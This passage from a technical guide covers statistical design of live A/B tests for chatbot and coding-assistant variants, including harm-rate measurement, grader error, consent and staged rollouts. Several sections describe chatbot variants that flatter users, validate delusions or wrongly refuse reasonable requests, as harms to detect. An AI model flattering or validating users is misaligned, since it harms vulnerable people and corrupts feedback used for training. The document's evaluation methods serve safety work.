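With three variants and 40,000 users, the rule assigns about 14,640 users to the control and about 8,450 to each variant. If 5% of users click thumbs-down, the standard error of each comparison with the control is 0.30 percentage points, down from 0.31 under an equal split. But the standard error of a comparison between two variants rises from 0.31 to 0.34. The rule therefore suits a developer who mainly wants to know whether any variant is worse than production, while an equal split is better for one who expects to release one of the three and wants to find the best.

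The square-root rule also assumes that all arms start and stop together. In one drug-trial design in *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials* (2023), the second treatment started later than the first and ran alone with the control only briefly. While both treatments were running, the best split was 16 patients to the second, 8 to the first and 17 to the control. The square-root rule would have given each treatment 12. Arms with noisier outcomes should also get more users. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) arrives at the square-root rule as the choice for an experimenter who can't tell which arm is noisier.

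A deployed model often has plenty of users available for a test. Those outside the test already use the production model, so enlarging the control group exposes no one to an untested variant. If each variant has n users and the control has r times as many, the variance of the estimated difference between a variant and the control is (σ²/n)(1 + 1/r), where σ² is the variance of the metric across users. Raising r from 1 to 8 reduces it by 44%. A developer who wants to limit exposure to untested variants should fix n at the smallest useful size and make the control as large as other experiments allow. The extra control users must come from the same random draw as everyone else in the test and be logged in the same way.

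### Sample ratio mismatch and A/A tests

Before looking at any outcome, the developer should check that the share of users in each arm matches the plan. A sample ratio mismatch is a gap between the planned and observed shares that is too large to attribute to chance. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports that about 6% of the company's A/B tests had one.

Microsoft's MSN site tested increasing the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16, and engagement seemed to fall. But the split of users between the two versions also didn't match the planned one. Some people had engaged so heavily with the longer display that a filter classified them as bots and deleted their data. After the team restored those users, the longer display was significantly more engaging.

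The check is a chi-square test, which adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the arms. Suppose a developer plans three equal arms and finds 10,050, 10,020 and 9,500 users in the data. The expected count is about 9,857 per arm, the statistic is 19.4, and the p-value is about 0.00006. Microsoft treats any p-value below 0.0005 as a mismatch and withholds the results until the test passes. The low threshold keeps false alarms rare, and real faults usually produce p-values far below it.

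Here the data for variant C are missing around 500 people. Some users may have left before the app recorded anything because C's replies were slow, or a privacy filter may have removed conversations about self-harm, of which C had more. In the second case, the missing users would be the ones who matter most for safety.

A metric that counts only some users can introduce a similar bias. At Meta, Nie and colleagues define engagement depth as total engagement divided by the number of users who engaged. If a variant's opening message puts off casual users, its depth can rise even though total use falls, because the remaining users are the enthusiasts. Meta also reports engagement breadth, which averages over all users assigned to the variant and would fall. Selecting users only by what they did before the test avoids this bias.

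An A/A test serves the same version to every arm, so any difference comes from chance or a fault in the experiment. Without a fault, about 5% of comparisons should be significant at the 0.05 level. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) describes an A/A test that exposed a mismatch caused by the assignment software, which also correlated assignments between experiments. A user may be in hundreds of tests at once, so this kind of fault could make people who get variant C more likely to get a redesigned app as well. The comparison would then mix the effects of the two changes, even if each arm had the expected number of users.

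### Length of the test

People use chatbots and coding assistants differently on weekdays and weekends, so Meta's guide advises running tests for whole weeks. The required sample size alone is a poor basis for choosing a test's length. In the guide's example, each variant needs 1,873 interactions, which an app with 2,000 interactions a day would collect in two days. The calculation also assumes that interactions are independent, but the guide assigns versions by user, so the true requirement is probably higher.

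The Copilot tests lasted 5 to 14 days, and the software-agent tests two to three weeks. None of these tests was long enough to show slow effects, such as growing emotional reliance on a chatbot. The developer should set the test length in advance, because stopping when the results look good produces false positives.

### Keeping the client and system prompt fixed

The client is the software between the user and the model. In Copilot, it controls when the model is called for a suggestion and how that suggestion is displayed. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports two tests of the same final model against the same production system, one with the existing client and one with four changes to the client.

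| Change from control | New model only | New model and new client |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.24% (p = 0.049) | −10.06% (p = 0.045) |
| Characters kept after 30 seconds | −13.27% (p = 0.0005) | −3.25% (p = 0.26) |
| Time to display | −10.82% (p < 0.0001) | −11.00% (p < 0.0001) |

The team would have had good reason to reject the model after the test with the old client, but it released the model after the test with the new one. The difference in dismissals between the two tests is only a rough estimate of the client's effect, because the tests used different users and neither result for dismissals would be significant after a correction for the 12 metrics in each test. A third comparison provides better evidence because both arms used the final model and differed in only one client setting, which stops an ignored suggestion from reappearing in another form. The setting reduced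 dismissals by 22.40% (p < 0.0001) but made suggestions 4.27% slower to appear.

So the fall in dismissals is the combined effect of the new models and client, and much of it may be due to the client. The old models might have improved with some of the same changes. A developer can separate the effects by using four arms that pair the old and new models with the old and new clients, provided that every pairing works.

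In a chatbot, the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation, can cause the same confusion. If a variant has a new prompt with instructions to be careful with medical questions, a fall in bad medical advice may come entirely from the prompt rather than the fine-tuning. Giving every arm the same prompt solves this, but a prompt that engineers wrote around the old model's habits may put new variants at a disadvantage. A fair compromise is to compare the variants under one prompt, then test the winner with its own prompt as a separate arm. Meta's guide recommends saving the prompt, model and generation settings as a single version, so that the team knows what each user received and can restore it.

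### Leakage through shared training data

Random assignment separates users into groups, but their data may end up in the same training set. Brennan and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias. In the large recommendation system they studied, the treatment promoted recently published content in some countries. Engagement with that content was also higher in control countries where, before the test, users had watched or read similar things to users in the treated countries. The control algorithm had learned from the data that treated users generated about the new content.

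Leakage can even reverse a result. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, analyse an algorithm that always recommends whatever has worked best so far. On its own, it performs badly because it settles too early on a mediocre option. In a test with shared data, it outperforms a rival that explores the alternatives, because it learns from the rival's failures without having to try those options itself. As a check, they suggest raising the apparent winner's share of traffic in steps. If average performance over all users gets worse as that share grows, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

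Chat models are less exposed to this because their weights usually stay the same throughout a week-long test. Leakage within a test is still possible if the arms share a component that keeps learning, such as a safety filter. The larger risk is in the next round of training. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the first had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth. The version users talk to therefore affects what the next model learns. If a developer rejects a variant for flattering people but keeps the thumbs-up clicks it received in the training data, the next model may learn to flatter people too.

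The simplest remedy is to record which version wrote each reply and train each variant only on its own arm's data. This leaves less data for each, and Brennan and colleagues warn that the loss can hurt one arm more than another, especially when the arms differ in size. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, instead keeps all the data and weights it. Suppose half of users are in the treatment arm, but 80% of a certain kind of example comes from that arm. Each example of that kind gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when the treatment model trains and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when the control trains. In principle, each model then learns from the mix of data it would have produced alone. The method depends on accurately estimating how likely each kind of example is to come from each arm, which may be hard for free-form conversation.

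### Fixed shares or a bandit

A fixed split keeps sending users to a variant even when it is clearly doing badly. A multi-armed bandit is an algorithm that moves traffic towards the better-performing variants as results come in. In Thompson sampling, which Meta's guide offers as an advanced option, the algorithm draws a plausible success rate for each variant from the data so far and serves the variant with the highest draw. Variants with poor results have the highest draw less often, so they get fewer users.

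Shifting traffic toward the variant that is performing better reduces the number of people who receive a disappointing one, but it complicates the statistics. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (Li, Rafferty and colleagues, 2026) explains that when two variants are identical and one has bad luck early on, the algorithm stops choosing it, so its estimate stays too low while the other's keeps getting more accurate. In the paper's simulations, an ordinary test with a nominal error rate of 5% found a false difference 10.8% of the time when both variants had an average reward of 0.7. The researchers reduced this to 4.9% by simulating many experiments in which the same algorithm chose between identical variants, and using the results to set the significance threshold.

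*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) likewise traces a source of bias to the small samples that efficient bandits take from weaker arms. A systematic review of health research, *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (2026), concludes that experimenters should judge the allocation method and the analysis together and check the accuracy of estimates and intervals as well as error rates.

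No correction can supply data that the bandit never collected. Suppose variant C seriously harms 1 user in 1,000. A fixed arm of 10,000 users would contain about 10 such cases. If the bandit stops assigning users to C after the first 500 because C gets few thumbs-up clicks, there is only a 39% chance of seeing even one. That may not matter if the developer drops C for good, but it does if the developer reuses C's training recipe in a later model. The bandit can also assign too few users to the control, which weakens every safety comparison.

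A bandit may also increase harm during the test. If the reward is thumbs-up clicks and variant B gets them by flattering users, the algorithm will send more and more people to B. Penalizing harm in the reward helps only with common harms, because rare ones appear too slowly to affect how the algorithm divides traffic. A bandit is fine for choosing between two harmless greetings, but fixed traffic shares are the better default for fine-tuned variants with unknown side effects, with a rule agreed beforehand for withdrawing a variant that does clear damage.

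### Side-by-side votes and usage

A live product can also ask users to choose between two replies to the same message. Like paired comparisons offline, this removes much of the noise from different people asking different things. Before the launch, Nie and colleagues had raters compare successive versions this way. After every vote, the researchers continued the conversation with one of the two replies, picked at random, so that the history wouldn't favour either model. New versions won between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. Small A/B tests of three of these versions also showed higher engagement, though some of the intervals included zero.

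A vote captures a user's first impression of one reply, so it can't show whether the advice worked or whether the user came back the next day. Usage data cover the whole experience but are harder to interpret. Someone who sends more messages may be enjoying the conversation, or may be repeating a question because the first answer was wrong. A flattering reply can both win the vote and increase use, so agreement between the two measures is weak evidence that a variant is safe.

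Collecting votes can also contaminate a usage test, because a user who sees two replies is exposed to both versions. The developer should collect votes from a separate random group.

### Eligibility and consent

Before assigning users to variants, the developer decides who can enter the test. Copilot's tests were run on users of the stable release of the VS Code editor, and Meta's were run on "eligible users" of its AI characters. The results apply directly only to people like those who took part.

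Many developers would want to keep children and people in distress out of live tests of an unproven model. But if they then release the winning variant to everyone, these groups will receive it without any live evidence that it is safe for them. Suppose 10% of users are vulnerable, and a variant raises their rate of harm from 2 to 6 per 1,000 while leaving everyone else's at 0.2. A test that excludes the vulnerable users will find no difference, however many other users it includes. After release, the overall rate will roughly double, from 0.38 to 0.78 per 1,000, which is 400 more people harmed per million users.

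The developer could keep the excluded groups on the old model until it has separate evidence about them. It could start by replaying their past conversations through the new variants, where privacy rules allow, and then run a small test within each group, with close human monitoring and, for children, a parent's permission. Including these groups in the main test but reporting only the average would be little better than leaving them out, because the average can hide a large rise in a small group.

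People may also become distressed during the test, possibly because of the variant. Moving them back to the old model may protect them, but deleting them from the results would hide any harm the variant caused. Medical trials avoid this with intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every participant in the arm they started in, whatever treatment they later receive. The same rule should apply to users who switch back by choice.

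Asking for consent also affects who remains in the sample. If the developer asks for volunteers and then assigns them at random, the arms are still comparable, but the result may not hold for people who declined. Telling everyone about the test without revealing their arm changes their behaviour less than labelling the new version does.

Companies can argue that they could lawfully release the same update to everyone without asking for consent, which would expose more people and teach the companies less. This is a fair defence of testing small changes under general terms of service. It is much weaker when the developer has a specific reason to expect harm from a variant, because the users who receive it then face a risk that only the company knows about. For example, a company testing more affectionate replies on people who use a chatbot for companionship should get their explicit consent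 and give them an easy way to return to the old version.

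## Measuring harm rates in a live comparison

A test large enough to compare how much users like two models can be far too small to compare how often the models cause harm. With about 31,000 users per arm, a developer has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% in the share who click thumbs-down. Suppose that in the same test the control gives dangerous advice to 1 user in 10,000 and a variant gives it to 2 in 10,000. The developer can expect about three cases in the control arm and six in the variant arm. Two identical models would often differ by that much, so the test has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the doubling.

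Adding users to a live comparison does not help measure a harm that nobody is counting. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that in spring 2025, while OpenAI was updating GPT-4o, its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

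### What to count

The most direct approach is to have a language model grade a sample of replies from each arm and count those that show a defined behaviour. Williams and colleagues report such counts per 100,000 replies. Their counts for GPT-5.4 include 3.7 for unsafe help with self-harm and 322.3 for fabricated facts. The rates often varied more from week to week within a single release than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI also adjusted system prompts. Last month's rate is therefore a poor substitute for one measured in a control arm during the test.

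The rate of harmful replies can fall while users receive more of them. Suppose the control gives 10 harmful replies per 100,000, and each user gets 50 replies a week. A more engaging variant gives 9 per 100,000, but each user gets 60 replies a week. The rate per reply falls by 10%, while the weekly number of harmful replies per 1,000 users rises from 5.0 to 5.4. A developer should look at both rates and give more weight to the rate per user.

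Simple counts also ignore severity. GPT-5.4 produced 63.4 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns. A variant with 10 fewer of these and one more case of unsafe help with self-harm would have a lower total. If the developer counts each self-harm case as 100 cases of harassment, the weighted total rises by 90. The weights are value judgements, and the developer should set them before the test. Heavy weights make the total noisier. In a sample of 100,000 turns, chance alone would typically move the self-harm count by about 2 and the weighted total by almost 200.

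A model that refused every request would have a harm rate of zero, so developers also need to measure wrongful refusals. At Meta, Nie and colleagues had each version reply to saved prompts, and a language model marked the replies that refused a reasonable request. This measures how often wrongful refusals happen, but not whether users then rephrase, give up or turn to a product with weaker safeguards. A yes-or-no label can also miss a reply that technically answers but leaves out the useful part.

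User reports cost little to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to define, but people rarely report what they enjoy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. This share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, and one reason the paper gives for under-reporting is that some users were looking for the content. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery is similarly unlikely to complain. Preference votes can also miss safety differences. When OpenAI tested safety summaries, a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge over time, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them.

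### How many users a test needs

Let p₁ be the share of users harmed in the control arm and p₂ the share harmed in the variant's arm. The number of users needed in each arm is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. To detect an increase from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the developer needs 7.85 × 0.00029995 / 0.0001², or about 235,000 independent users per arm.

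OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among about 0.07% of users each week and in 0.01% of messages. Both figures describe the users' condition rather than the model's behavior, so a rise in a variant's arm could mean that the variant was making people worse, or that it was easier to confide in and more people mentioned symptoms they already had. To tell these apart, the developer would also have to grade the model's replies.

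| Share of users in the control arm | Doubling | 50% rise | 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (such as thumbs-down clicks) | 430 | 1,500 | 31,000 |
| 0.07% (possible psychosis or mania) | 34,000 | 112,000 | 2.4 million |
| 0.01% | 235,000 | 785,000 | 16.5 million |

For a rare harm that rises by a factor of k, the number of users needed per arm is close to 7.85 × (1 + k) / [(k − 1)² × p₁]. Multiplying by p₁ gives the expected number of cases in the control arm, which depends only on k. Detecting a doubling takes about 24 control cases, and detecting a 10% rise takes about 1,650. The rarer the harm, the more users it takes to collect those cases.

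ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in 2025, so 2.4 million is 0.3% of them. For OpenAI, the main drawback of such a test is exposing that many people to an unproven model. A service with 500,000 users could detect a doubling of the harm rate from 0.07% but not a 10% rise. It could instead track a more common behaviour that plausibly leads to the harm, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. If 2% of users encountered this behaviour, about 81,000 users per arm would be enough to detect a 10% rise in it. Tracking the behaviour is useful only if the harm rises and falls with it.

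### When a test finds no cases

If a harm affects a share p of users, the probability of seeing no cases among n independent users is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the upper 95% confidence limit on the harm rate when no cases are seen. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. If a developer finds no cases among 10,000 users, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 240,000 people out of 800 million.

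*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If the 10,000 users include 400 teenagers, the limit for teenagers is 0.75%, 25 times the limit for the whole arm.

The rule assumes that the developer detects every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Language-model graders can miss many failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions, describes a grader that recognised only about a fifth of failure patterns and in one case reported no defects at all. If a grader catches a fifth of harmful cases, finding none among n users gives an upper limit of 15/n instead of 3/n.

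### Ruling out a regression

Suppose a developer gives the control and a variant to 20,000 users each, and finds possible signs of psychosis or mania in 14 control users (0.07%) and 17 variant users (0.085%). The difference is not significant (p = 0.59), but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to +0.07 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with the variant cutting the rate by more than half or doubling it. A developer who takes "no significant difference" to mean "safe" would release the variant without knowing whether it lowers or raises the rate.

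A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that the variant is not unacceptably worse than the control. The developer sets a margin, Δ, at the smallest worsening it would refuse to accept, and the variant passes only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is below Δ. With a margin of 0.035 points, half the control's rate, the variant above would fail.

To plan the test, the developer assumes that the two versions are equally safe and calculates how many users would give the variant an 80% chance of passing:

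n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / Δ².

At a harm rate of 0.07%, a non-inferiority test needs about 90,000 users per arm for a margin of 0.035 percentage points, and about 2.2 million per arm for a margin of 0.007. With too few users, a non-inferiority test will usually fail a safe variant and delay the developer, while an ordinary test will usually pass a dangerous one.

The formula doesn't determine what margin the developer should choose. Across 800 million weekly users, even a margin of 0.007 percentage points would allow up to 56,000 more people a week to show these signs. It seems best to state the margin as a number of people as well as a percentage, so the people approving the release can see what they are agreeing to.

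In a very large test, a variant can pass a non-inferiority test and still be demonstrably worse than the control. With 10 million users per arm, 7,000 cases in the control and 7,300 in the variant, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.0007 to 0.0053 percentage points. The whole interval is above zero and below a margin of 0.007. Schultzberg and colleagues describe a rule at Spotify that would reject this variant. A change must pass the non-inferiority test on every guardrail, and no metric may be significantly worse than in the control. The second condition matters for harm rates because small accepted losses can add up over successive releases.

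### Several guardrails at once

Schultzberg and colleagues show that running more non-inferiority tests doesn't require making each one stricter when a change has to pass them all. Statisticians usually make tests stricter in this way because more tests mean more chances of a false positive. But suppose a variant is worse than the margin on emotional reliance. The developer can release it by mistake only if it wrongly passes the emotional reliance test. The probability of this is at most 2.5% under the rule above, and requiring the variant to pass nine more tests can't increase it.

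The extra tests make it harder for a safe variant to pass. If each of ten independent guardrails has 80% power, a harmless variant passes all ten only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. The developer should therefore divide the acceptable 20% risk of wrongly failing a safe variant among the ten tests, which gives each a 2% risk and so requires 98% power. This takes roughly twice as many users as 80% power. Guardrails that tend to rise and fall together reduce the overall pass rate less, so each test may need less than 98% power.

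The usual correction for multiple comparisons applies to tests for a significant worsening, because a single false alarm can block the release. With 20 independent harm categories and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a harmless variant would trigger at least one alarm 64% of the time. Spotify divides the significance level among these tests. For severe harms, a developer may do better to keep the uncorrected level and investigate the false alarms, because the correction also makes real regressions harder to detect.

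### How grader mistakes distort a rare rate

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Its sensitivity, r, is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless replies that it flags. If the true harm rate is θ, the grader will report a rate of about

rθ + f(1 − θ).

When harm is rare, nearly all replies are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Dobi and colleagues point out that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. If the grader's sensitivity were 90%, the measured rate would be 0.19%. If a variant then doubled the true rate to 0.2%, the measured rate would rise to 0.28%, an increase of only 47%. To detect the change, the developer would need almost twice as many replies as with a perfect grader.

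Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (reported rate − f) / (r − f).

Here it gives (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%, which is correct. In practice, the developer has to estimate r and f from replies that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that allows for errors in both estimates and in the sample of replies. When harm is rare, most of the uncertainty can come from f. If people label 2,000 harmless replies and the grader wrongly flags two, the estimate of f is 0.1%, but its standard error is 0.07 points. The corrected harm rate is then 0.1% give or take 0.15 points, a range that includes zero.

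People could instead review every flagged reply. This grader would flag about 1,900 out of a million replies, which is a manageable number. Careful review would remove most of the false alarms, but it wouldn't find the harmful replies that the grader missed. The reviewers shouldn't know which arm a reply came from. But even experts disagree about what counts as harmful. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies to people in distress were acceptable, they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

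If the grader is equally accurate for both arms, its mistakes shrink the difference between them but don't reverse it. A grader that is more accurate for one arm than the other is a greater danger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on difficult biology questions. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but a language-model judge, Mistral Large, rated Gemma 12.7 points lower because it judged Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. A different correction, which used separately labelled answers for each model, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which was the right direction but about three times the true gap.

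Variants of one model probably resemble each other more than Gemma resembles Qwen, but their harm rates also differ less, so a smaller bias could reverse the result. A warmer-toned variant, for example, might encourage a delusion so gently that the grader misses it. Developers should therefore have people label some replies from every arm and check whether the grader's error rates differ between arms. Fiedler treats a clear difference as a reason to weaken the conclusion, not to search for the most favourable correction.

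### When one user accounts for many cases

The sample-size formula assumes independent units, but harmful turns tend to cluster. Suppose graders find 12 harmful turns in the control arm, each from a different user, and 30 in the variant's arm, 20 of them from one long conversation and the other 10 from different users. A test that treats turns as independent gives a p-value of about 0.005, yet the number of users with a harmful turn is 12 in the control arm and 11 in the variant's. Someone should read the long conversation, which may be the test's most important finding, but a single event is weak evidence of how often the variant will behave this way with other users.

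Clustering also increases the number of turns needed, just as it does when one user has several conversations. If each user contributes 50 turns and the correlation between a user's turns is 0.05, the test needs 3.45 times as many turns. Detecting a doubling of the harm rate from 1 in 10,000 turns then takes about 812,000 turns per arm instead of 235,000, which requires about 16,000 users per arm.

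A bootstrap can account for both clustering and grader mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to study AI reviews of scientific papers, where pairs of comments on the same paper are not independent. The researchers drew 82 papers at random from the original 82, with repeats allowed, and kept all the pairs from each paper drawn. They did this 10,000 times, each time also drawing new plausible values for the grader's accuracy and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the confidence interval. In a chatbot test, the developer would draw users at random within each arm and keep all the data from each user drawn. The interval would still be rough if only a few users had harmful turns.

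### Labelling more of the risky conversations

The developer can use an automatic risk score to label a larger share of the suspicious replies, since labelling at random wastes most of the effort on harmless ones. Each labelled reply then gets a weight to correct for the imbalance. Suppose an arm has a million replies and the risk score flags 10,000 as suspicious. People label 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other 990,000.

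| Group | Replies | Labelled | Harmful | Weight per label | Estimated harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Other | 990,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 198 | 198 |

The estimated harm rate is 398 in a million, or about 40 per 100,000. Without the weights, it would be 101 in 10,000, about 25 times too high. But the single harmful reply in the second group accounts for half of the estimate. If the sample had missed that reply, the estimate would have been 20 per 100,000. The developer should therefore label a reasonable number of ordinary-looking replies, and every reply must have some chance of selection. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out any harm that the risk score can't detect.

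Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations with the same number of labels when they favoured posts with high risk scores. In a simulation, sampling posts in proportion to their risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Favouring risky posts much more strongly made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was under proportional sampling, because a few low-risk posts had very large weights.

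This method reduces the number of labels needed, but not the number of users. If only three people in an arm come to harm, even perfect labelling will find only three cases, and the comparison will remain just as uncertain.

### Averages that hide a vulnerable group

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5–15% of the population, are among those most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation. Suppose they make up 5% of users and a variant is better for most people but worse for them.

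| Group | Share of users | Harm rate, control | Harm rate, variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to delusions | 5% | 0.40% | 0.80% |
| Everyone else | 95% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| All users | 100% | 0.0675% | 0.0685% |

No realistic test would detect the change in the average. To detect the doubling in the vulnerable group, the developer would need about 5,800 vulnerable users per arm, which means about 117,000 users per arm if it doesn't specifically recruit vulnerable users.

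It is hard to tell who belongs to the group. The developer can define the group by what users did before the test, but this requires inferring something about their mental health from private conversations. Less sensitive groupings, such as age band or hours of use in the previous month, may include some of the same people. The developer should choose a few groups in advance, because if it compares dozens, some will look worse by chance.

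### Harms slower than the test

A test of a million people for one week can't replace a test of 20,000 people for a year. If a harm takes at least three weeks to develop, the one-week test will find no new cases however many users it has, and the rule of three will give a low upper limit on the harm rate that applies only to the first week.

Some of the worst reported effects of chatbots happened slowly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and described effects that lasted for weeks or months. They also reported on a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused the problems, since people who were already struggling may have turned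 to the chatbot more. But the finding makes a rise in use an ambiguous result, particularly if it comes from people who already spend hours a day with the model.

Grading replies one at a time can miss a slow harm that is already happening. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across many messages that look ordinary on their own. To catch them, a grader would need to read several weeks of a user's conversations, which costs more and intrudes further on privacy. The developer can limit both by reading the conversations of only a small random sample of users from each arm, and can keep those users on their assigned versions after the main test ends.

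## Staged rollouts and the regressions they can hide

A variant that does well in a live test has still reached only a small share of users. Companies usually release it to the rest in a staged rollout. They raise the share who get it, check the results, and then either raise the share again or go back. This limits the damage if the variant has a fault that earlier tests missed. It also changes which users and days the results come from, which makes them easy to misread.

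### How a staged rollout works

Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how LinkedIn does this. The company ran over 5,000 experiments a year, and the average one took four steps of about six days each to reach everyone. The paper divides a rollout into four phases:

1. The company gives the new version to a small share of users, such as 1%, and moves through 5%, 10% and 25% as soon as the risk seems tolerable.
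2. It stays at 50% for at least a week to measure the effect. If q is the new version's share, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/[q(1 − q)], which is smallest at 50% and about 25 times larger at 1%.
3. If engineers are worried about server load, they pause at a share such as 75% for a day or less.
4. In some cases, the company keeps around 5% of users on the old version for a month or more, to see whether the effect lasts.

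In the first phase, an algorithm recommends each step. It defines risk as the size of the change in a metric, times the share of users it affects, times the share of traffic at the proposed step. Suppose a metric gets 4% worse among affected users, half of all users are affected, and the company tolerates an overall loss of 0.3%. The new version can then go to at most 15% of traffic, so the algorithm would recommend the 10% step. The algorithm also sets a minimum for the last two factors, so that a very bad change counts as risky however few people get it. It treats improvements as a risk too, because LinkedIn has seen rises in a metric turn out to be bad. This rule would make sense for chatbots, where a jump in use may mean the model has become more flattering.

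If a week of data isn't enough to determine whether the risk is tolerable, the algorithm recommends expanding the rollout anyway. That may be reasonable for a change to a web page, but for a language model it would let through any variant whose harms are too rare to measure in a week. A developer could instead require the variant to pass a non-inferiority test before the rollout goes beyond 50%.

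### Dilution

Suppose a service handles a million turns a day, of which 10 in every 100,000 are harmful, and it sends 1% of its traffic to a variant that doubles this rate. The other 99% of turns are as safe as before, so the overall rate rises by only 1%, from 10 to 10.1 per 100,000. That adds one harmful turn a day to about 100, while chance alone typically moves the daily count by 10.

A variant that multiplies the harm rate by k and receives a share q of traffic multiplies the overall rate by 1 + q(k − 1). If the variant doubles the harm rate, the overall rate is 10% higher at a 10% share and 50% higher at a 50% share. A regression that was there from the first day therefore seems to develop slowly as the rollout expands, and the developer may blame something else that changed in the meantime.

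Comparing the variant directly with a control removes the dilution, but is still slow when the variant gets a small share of traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, the developer needs about 158,000 turns from the variant, even if all other traffic serves as the control and every turn is independent. That takes 16 days at a 1% share and less than two days at 10%. Users receive about 16 extra harmful turns over either period, so staying at 1% spreads the harm over more days without reducing how much occurs before the developer can detect it.

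Xu and colleagues make the same point about revenue. If a change cuts revenue by 1%, testing it on 10% of traffic for two weeks loses more money than testing it on 50% for two days, and only the second test is large enough to detect the loss.

Small shares are much more useful when the delay doesn't depend on the amount of data. If staff take three days to investigate a complaint and act on it, the variant in this example causes about 3 extra harmful turns at a 1% share and 300 after full release. A developer therefore has good reason to spend the first few days at a small share, looking for obvious faults and reading complaints, but little reason to stay there waiting for statistical significance.

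### Pooling days with different shares

A developer can also get the wrong answer by combining all the data from a rollout. In this example, the service again has a million turns a day, and the new version's share rises from 1% on the first day to 50% on the second.

| | New version: harmful turns | Per 10,000 | Old version: harmful turns | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (1% share) | 23 of 10,000 | 23.0 | 1,980 of 990,000 | 20.0 |
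| Day 2 (50% share) | 600 of 500,000 | 12.0 | 500 of 500,000 | 10.0 |
| Both days pooled | 623 of 510,000 | 12.2 | 2,480 of 1,490,000 | 16.6 |

The new version's harm rate was 15% higher than the old version's on the first day and 20% higher on the second, but 27% lower in the pooled data. Both versions had a lower harm rate on the second day, perhaps because fewer people asked risky questions. That day supplied 98% of the new version's turns but only 34% of the old version's, which made the new version look better in the pooled data.

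Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca and colleagues, 2009) warns that gradual rollouts at Microsoft made it easy to pick the wrong winner this way.

The remedy is to compare the versions within each day, then combine the daily comparisons using the same weights for both. A simple average over the two days gives 17.5 harmful turns per 10,000 for the new version and 15.0 for the old. The first day's figure for the new version rests on only 23 cases, so it would be better to weight the second day more heavily. With the Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard way of doing this, the new version's rate is about 20% higher.

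The developer can also avoid the problem by giving the variant and a designated control group equal shares of traffic at every step, such as 1% each and then 10% each, and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. This loses some precision, but each day then has the same weight in both groups. The same problem can arise if the rollout reaches some countries or devices before others, because harm rates can vary as much between these as between days.

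### Baselines that drift

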